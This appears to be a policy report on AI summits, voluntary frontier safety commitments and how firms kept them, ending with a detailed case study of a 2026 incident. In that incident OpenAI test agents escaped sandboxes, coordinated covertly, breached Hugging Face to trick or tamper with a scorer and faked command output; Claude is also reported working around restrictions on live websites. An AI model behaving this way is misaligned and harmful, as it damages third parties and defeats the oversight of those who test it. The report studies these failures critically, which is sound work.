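The summit declarations quickly moved away from severe risk. It was the main subject at Bletchley and was treated more precisely in Seoul, but the declaration issued nine months later did not mention it. Declarations are an imperfect measure of governments' priorities, because they contain only what every signatory will accept and leave out discussions in other sessions. But a joint text is the main thing a summit produces, and governments that considered severe risk urgent would have had reason to push for a sentence about it.

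The institutions' work continued without support from the later declarations, because national governments and research institutes paid for it and employed the staff. UK AISI was still testing unreleased models in 2026. The Network ran its largest exercise five months after the Paris summit and was still issuing guidance in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues published their second full report in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

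UK AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in the month of the Paris summit, and the American institute and the Network dropped "safety" from theirs later that year. A new name can be a sign of weaker political support, but it is a poor guide to an institute's work. UK AISI reported some of its most worrying results on hacking after it changed its name.

Nobody outside the summits had the job of writing common thresholds or turning voluntary promises into law, so those plans depended on the next host's interest and lapsed. Their loss is probably the most damaging effect of the drift, because governments kept the bodies that measure dangerous abilities but did not agree on how much danger would be too much. If Britain finds that a model has become much better at hacking, no summit agreement obliges the developer or any government to respond.

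The summit outcomes that have lasted date from the first two summits, Bletchley and Seoul. Paris and New Delhi produced no new body for testing frontier models and no new procedure for acting on test results. The UN Panel is a partial exception because the Paris summit gave it political support, although the General Assembly created it.

### The case for a wider agenda

The organisers of the later summits had serious reasons for changing the agenda. UVEK and EDA observed that industrial countries had dominated the first three summits and few representatives came from the Global South, apart from India. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and no institute that could test a model. For their governments, the pressing questions may be whether people can afford AI, whether it works in their languages and who profits from it. According to The Week, India's approach "widened the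 lens" to include development, social inclusion and sustainability.

The summits have dealt with existing harms as well as frontier risks from the beginning. The Bletchley Declaration covers privacy, bias and the digital divide, and many participants at Bletchley wanted governments to tackle both kinds of risk with equal energy. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million there for AI projects in Africa. A series that discussed only catastrophes would have struggled to keep 87 countries interested, and the summits may need those countries' help later, for example to report incidents or to stop a developer from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

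However, a wider agenda can include severe risk. The Seoul ministers' statement has a section each on innovation and inclusivity, as well as the detailed passage on weapons and human oversight. Kenya, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to it, so the need to include developing countries cannot explain why later declarations left the passage out. The change of government in Washington, the hosts' wish to attract investment and the search for a text that almost everyone could sign are more likely causes, although the declarations alone cannot show how much each contributed.

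Some observers welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a turn from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The word "theoretical" was already out of date, since Bengio and colleagues had documented criminal use of AI earlier the same month.

### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates should follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

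The 2027 Geneva summit has two official priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the delegate in charge. Safety is again among the headline aims, but the announcement does not mention frontier AI or severe risk. The government has left room to add them. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the plan as open to new developments and promises public consultations before the summit.

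Switzerland expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs and is raising part of the money from sponsors, including private companies. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. That promise would be easier to check if the government also published each sponsor's contribution before the summit.

In consultations for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), contributors advised Switzerland to rely on its reputation as a trusted meeting place and to produce tools that would remain useful after the summit, such as AI infrastructure that outsiders can audit.

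The main criticism so far has come from the Swiss parliament. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is preparing the summit, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). By October, members of every parliamentary group were demanding that global AI risks become the summit's central subject, as Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

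Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further with a motion calling on the government to use the Geneva summit to begin work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government shared part of the concern but opposed the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

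The government does support a separate motion from all the parliamentary groups, which calls for more ambition and matching funding. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs it, argues in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that Geneva has to produce more than a group photograph. He asks for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and major banks. He also wants independent testing, since developers still largely check their own models, and proposes that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity do it. An agreement on extreme risks would need consent from governments that avoided the subject at the last two summits. Switzerland could expand its own institute without their consent, but it would still have to persuade foreign developers to give access to their models.

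## Whether companies kept their voluntary promises

Governments have not set common thresholds, so the main international yardstick for frontier developers is their own promises in Seoul. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. Outside reviewers gave most of these frameworks low marks. It is much harder to find out whether the companies do what their frameworks describe.

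### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and to use it to show how they were meeting eight commitments. AGORA reproduces the full text.

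| Paragraph | What the company promises | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before deployment, and before and during training | Assessment around training only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to check whether a model has crossed them | The company sets the thresholds |
| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
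| IV | To go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds, and otherwise not to develop or deploy the model at all | The company judges the remaining risk |
| V | To keep improving its assessments, thresholds and safeguards | No minimum effort |
| VI | To keep to paragraphs I to V, and to assign people and resources to the task | Accountability is internal |
| VII | To be open with the public, and to share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government | It may withhold what would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |
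| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework | It need not involve any |

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is the most demanding, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But a company can comply with it by raising a threshold. The preamble also allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain the changes publicly. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision, which dropped its unconditional promise about safeguards. Whether the revision broke the commitments depends on whether a company may revise paragraph IV itself or only its way of meeting it. The wording supports either reading, and no body has the authority to choose between them.

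### Who has published a framework

Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (May 2024) already had policies when they signed. Naver and Magic, a start-up that joined later, published theirs in mid-2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed in early February 2025, around the opening of the Paris summit. xAI issued a draft that month and a final version in August. Nvidia, another late signatory, is the twelfth company with a policy.

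Ten of the sixteen companies that made the promise in Seoul have published the kind of document they promised. The ten exclude IBM, which has only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on its devices. METR's online list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six signatories that have published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two of these, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed after Seoul and are not among the sixteen.

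The gaps matter because some of these companies build very capable models. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.2, one of the two open-weight models in UK AISI's July 2026 comparison. DeepSeek makes the other and never signed the Seoul commitments. Neither company had published a framework by the end of 2025.

A published framework can also leave out much of what the company promised. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is generous because METR recorded only whether a condition was present, not how firm it was.

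### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria were based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with a firm commitment scoring higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

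The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of commitments that at least one competitor has already written down. Still, they call their benchmark aspirational, and a young industry could be expected to do badly against standards that aviation took decades to develop.

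SaferAI's method has limits, most of which it acknowledges. A company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful, and a careful company that publishes little scores badly. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so its first place does not apply to the version now in force.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader but less detailed. For the latest edition (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. They used public material and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares the two sets of results for companies that signed in Seoul.

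| Company | SaferAI framework score | Framework grade in the Index | Overall grade in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | F | F |

Both reviews rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but neither finds that any company does well. They differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI rates the two almost equally, while Stelling and colleagues credit Meta for publishing concrete threat scenarios and mark Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves actions to its discretion, such as promising updates "if deemed necessary".

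Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral party. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their marks for openness. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

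The most serious finding in the Index, which does not depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. All four are among the six companies whose policies contained every element METR looked for. The reviewers did not criticize the other two, G42 and Microsoft, for this, but neither is usually first to reach a new level of capability.

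### Whether companies do what they promised

Outsiders can read a company's framework, but they rarely see the decisions the company makes under it. The most systematic study of conduct covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered red-team testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change and disease. The Seoul signatories affirmed nearly the same eight practices, in the same order, before their numbered commitments, so companies' record on the White House commitments is also evidence about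 their record on the practices affirmed in Seoul.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met these indicators. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

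Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, and it may have had good reasons not to disclose how. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

The wording of the July 2023 commitments made a firm verdict difficult in any case. They covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that never built one could claim it had nothing to comply with. No one asked the signatories for specific evidence of fulfilment or a progress report. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count, and suggest that companies publish a report on their progress within six months.

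Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document similar to a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, dropped those thresholds and instead describes quantitative limits that xAI "may utilize".

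There is also some evidence of companies keeping their promises. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes included "not training a model". The Seoul signatories promised this sort of restraint, but it is not clear that a threshold in OpenAI's framework prompted it.

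### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to state which governments and outside organisations test each model, and when.

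Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other outside testers. In the spring it had said that the model had no model card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

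The two sides were partly arguing about different paragraphs. Google's reply mostly concerned paragraph I, which requires a company to assess a model before deploying it. The parliamentarians mainly complained about openness, which paragraphs VII and VIII cover without setting a deadline. The commitments also do not define deployment. A company can therefore let the public use a model for weeks, call it experimental, publish the safety results afterwards and still argue that it has met the commitments.

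The parliamentarians had the better case on the purpose of the commitments, because an experimental model can give the same dangerous help as a finished one, and a safety report is most useful to outsiders before people start to rely on the model. Google had a defence based on the wording. The definition of "home government" also weakened Britain's position. This is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, so Google's is the American government, even though DeepMind is based in London. Nobody had the power to rule on the complaint, and it ended without a finding.

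### A common questionnaire from the G7

The Hiroshima Process partly addresses this kind of dispute, because every company answers the same questions. The G7 group of rich democracies began the process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. It publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, govern themselves, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and invest in safety research. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

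This is close to the progress report that Wang and colleagues recommend. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same question without searching through hundreds of documents, and can look for changes when a company updates its answers. But the companies write the answers themselves and choose how much detail to give. The questionnaire covers how they manage risk but sets no limit on that risk. It can make a missing practice easier to notice, but without checks, a false or flattering answer would look much like an honest one.

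### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All six had also signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in Seoul too, but they did not sign the accord.

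The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
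- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The concern about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The external auditor and the board committee are the most useful additions, because audit and oversight are among the weakest parts of existing frameworks. The accord is otherwise weaker than the Seoul commitments. The companies promise to fix problems, but the four layers include no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to withhold a model.

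There is no penalty for breaking the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping expectations modest, and they cannot see inside one another's companies.

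Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out a more practical gap, which is that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could still meet the commitment if it hired the firm that helped design its controls, or agreed a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work, all of which are ordinary in financial auditing.

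### What has happened under the accord since

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. The task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

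The accord had no dates, but officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own group to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
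| 31 December 2026 | Make public its plan and schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

These commitments are easier to check than anything in the original text. By February 2027, it should be possible to tell whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met. The commitment on board meetings is the weakest, since the companies "will aim" to hold them, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

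The deadlines are in an awkward order, because auditors may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against, and the boards hope to review compliance by the day those standards are due. METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic, so an auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to have much to tell a board in January. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, they report to the board committee, and unless the companies also publish the findings, the public will learn only that an audit took place.

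### Do promises prepare the ground for law or postpone it?

Yoshua Bengio called the 2024 Seoul commitments an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments likewise said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. On this view, voluntary promises let companies find out what is workable, and legislators can later require it of everyone.

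Frontier safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily, and California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice now build on them. Once several companies had published frameworks, it was hard for others to argue that writing one was impossible. Promises can also outlast a change of government. The commitments that companies made to the Biden administration were not withdrawn when its executive order on AI was rescinded.

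Wang and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that a public promise creates the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Events in Washington give this some support. Three years after the first White House commitments, the administration responded to a series of hacking incidents with another voluntary text. Its drafters wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but on the day of the signing Trump promised that he would neither limit AI development nor support calls for guardrails. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm.

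No one can know what Congress would have done without these promises, and opposition to regulation in Washington has other causes. On the evidence so far, promises have helped legislatures that already wanted to act by giving them a model to copy. They have also given an administration that did not want to regulate a way to respond to public concern.

Copying a voluntary practice into law also has a drawback. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. Such a law can enforce only the pledges a framework still contains, and four of the leading developers have already weakened their pledge to pause.

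## One incident examined by a company, an outside evaluator and a UN panel

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI, METR and the UN Scientific Panel had all published accounts of what happened, giving outsiders a rare view of how a company behaves when its safeguards fail.

### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

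The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the same service to reach the internet. They used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details they found online to run code on dozens of the company's servers and copy some private data. No person directed the individual steps. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

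According to Scientific American, Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and that the company had no evidence of changes to its public models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
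| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach |
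| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a post-mortem |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI issued its first public statement a day after it had connected its agents to the breach. In it, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

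In August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, which contain the early warnings that the July statement had left out. The most serious was an alert on 27 June. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing before the people leading the response understood the significance of the messages. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed.

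OpenAI blamed both the models and weaknesses in its own precautions. The agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The evaluation contributed to some of this behavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also not used its chain-of-thought monitoring, which tracks the reasoning models write out as they work, in these tests.

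OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. The technical report did not cover how OpenAI responds to signs of misalignment during training and testing, which the company was still reviewing. As a result, the public did not learn why the team that noticed the activity in May had not set off a wider response.

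### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chain of thought. METR took no payment, although OpenAI paid for the AI models used for much of the analysis.

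In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They used it to help each other cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. About 700 agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the internal research model accounted for most of the rest.

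The investigators found that most of the agents did not need to steal answers, because within four hours agents had found a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or credentials they could share.

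The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI used its own version, which did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In July, OpenAI described the attack as a search for test solutions. In August, drawing partly on the outside investigation, it still listed looking up solutions as a main cause but added the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer. The correction matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

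Greenblatt also reported that agents had faked the recorded output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on a narrow scope for the investigation. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine how the behaviour had begun in May, or how agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not vouch for it.

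The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the breach. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the most direct way to test explanations of the model's behaviour. The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to get through the transcripts in the time available. They judged one AI-written analysis substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive.

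OpenAI had the right to redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cases they note in the text, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They present strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but much less evidence about which features of training produced the behaviour or how easily OpenAI could have prevented the breach.

### The UN Panel's brief

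The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an unedited advance version 26 days after the two August reports. The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel did not examine the models or OpenAI's systems itself.

The Panel defines loss of control over an autonomous AI system as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. OpenAI did stop its agents, but stopping a system once doesn't mean people can do so reliably. The Panel called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

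In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. More capable agents might also understand the safeguards around them and plan ways around those safeguards.

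The Panel also considered the international side of the problem, which was outside METR's scope. A failure at one company can damage another company or cross a border, as the breach of Hugging Face partly showed. The Panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a good reason for an international body to collect reports from many companies. The Panel cannot demand such reports, and its brief centred on a single incident that the companies had already made public.

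The Panel's brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it keeps its findings about the incident separate from possible future developments. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but makes no recommendations. Readers could easily miss this because Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and the UN's news service headlined its report *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

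The press release is also less precise than the investigation about concealment. In it, the Panel warned that agents may hide their actions but did not explain that the agents in this case had mostly tried to fool a scoring program. METR and Redwood found little sign that agents had set out to deceive a human supervisor, which would be more alarming.

The Panel worked quickly for a UN body. Its much broader preliminary report had taken about three months. This time it had one incident to explain, others had already gathered the evidence, and world leaders were about to meet at the UN. It could work this fast only because OpenAI had published so much and had given METR access.

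Agreement among the three accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both METR and the Panel relied on records that OpenAI had kept, selected and released for events inside the company. If those records were incomplete, all three accounts could share the same gap. Hugging Face's post-mortem gave the Panel some evidence from outside OpenAI, since Hugging Face could observe the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI contributed to that post-mortem too.

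On 28 July, OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face breach. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes many other episodes that had come to light by mid-September. In one, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. In another, they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. OpenAI's July statement may still have been accurate, since it concerned only activity on the scale of the breach, but the August reports alone gave an incomplete picture of how often its agents misbehaved.

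### Whether to blame the model or the company

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in a model. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They wanted the Panel to put more weight on legal liability. The Panel had discussed liability but noted that it would be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

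OpenAI's own results support much of this criticism. When it repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had chosen to leave those protections out of the original test, and had given the agents many tasks that no model had ever solved.

But the test conditions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Some agents read the same message board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Training had also affected how agents behaved, since unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI was responsible for both the training and the test, and better security would not remove the need to fix the training. The Panel recognised some of this in a passage quoted by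 Tucker and colleagues, which says the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

Tucker and colleagues also warned against treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike intentions, because a model produces text that is plausible given its training and the situation. This is a fair caution about METR's finding on motive, which relies heavily on such text, but the agents' actions also support that finding. Many kept working on the attack for days after they had obtained the correct flag, and agents on the message board ran experiments to learn how the scorer worked. Without assuming anything about the agents' inner life, an investigator can infer from these actions that their behaviour was directed at the scorer.

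### Who had to respond

Neither METR nor the UN Panel could require OpenAI to respond to its findings, so OpenAI chose its own remedies. It shut down the internal research model, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. These steps delayed its model development, but OpenAI took them before the Panel published anything, and METR had no mandate to judge whether they were sufficient.

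According to The Decoder, soon after the breach became public, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. METR's president also testified before a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Governments applied firmer pressure when the US task force demanded reports of rogue behaviour and California filed a lawsuit in November.

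### How quickly Anthropic found its own incidents

An outside investigation can start only after somebody notices a problem. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during tests and internal work Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

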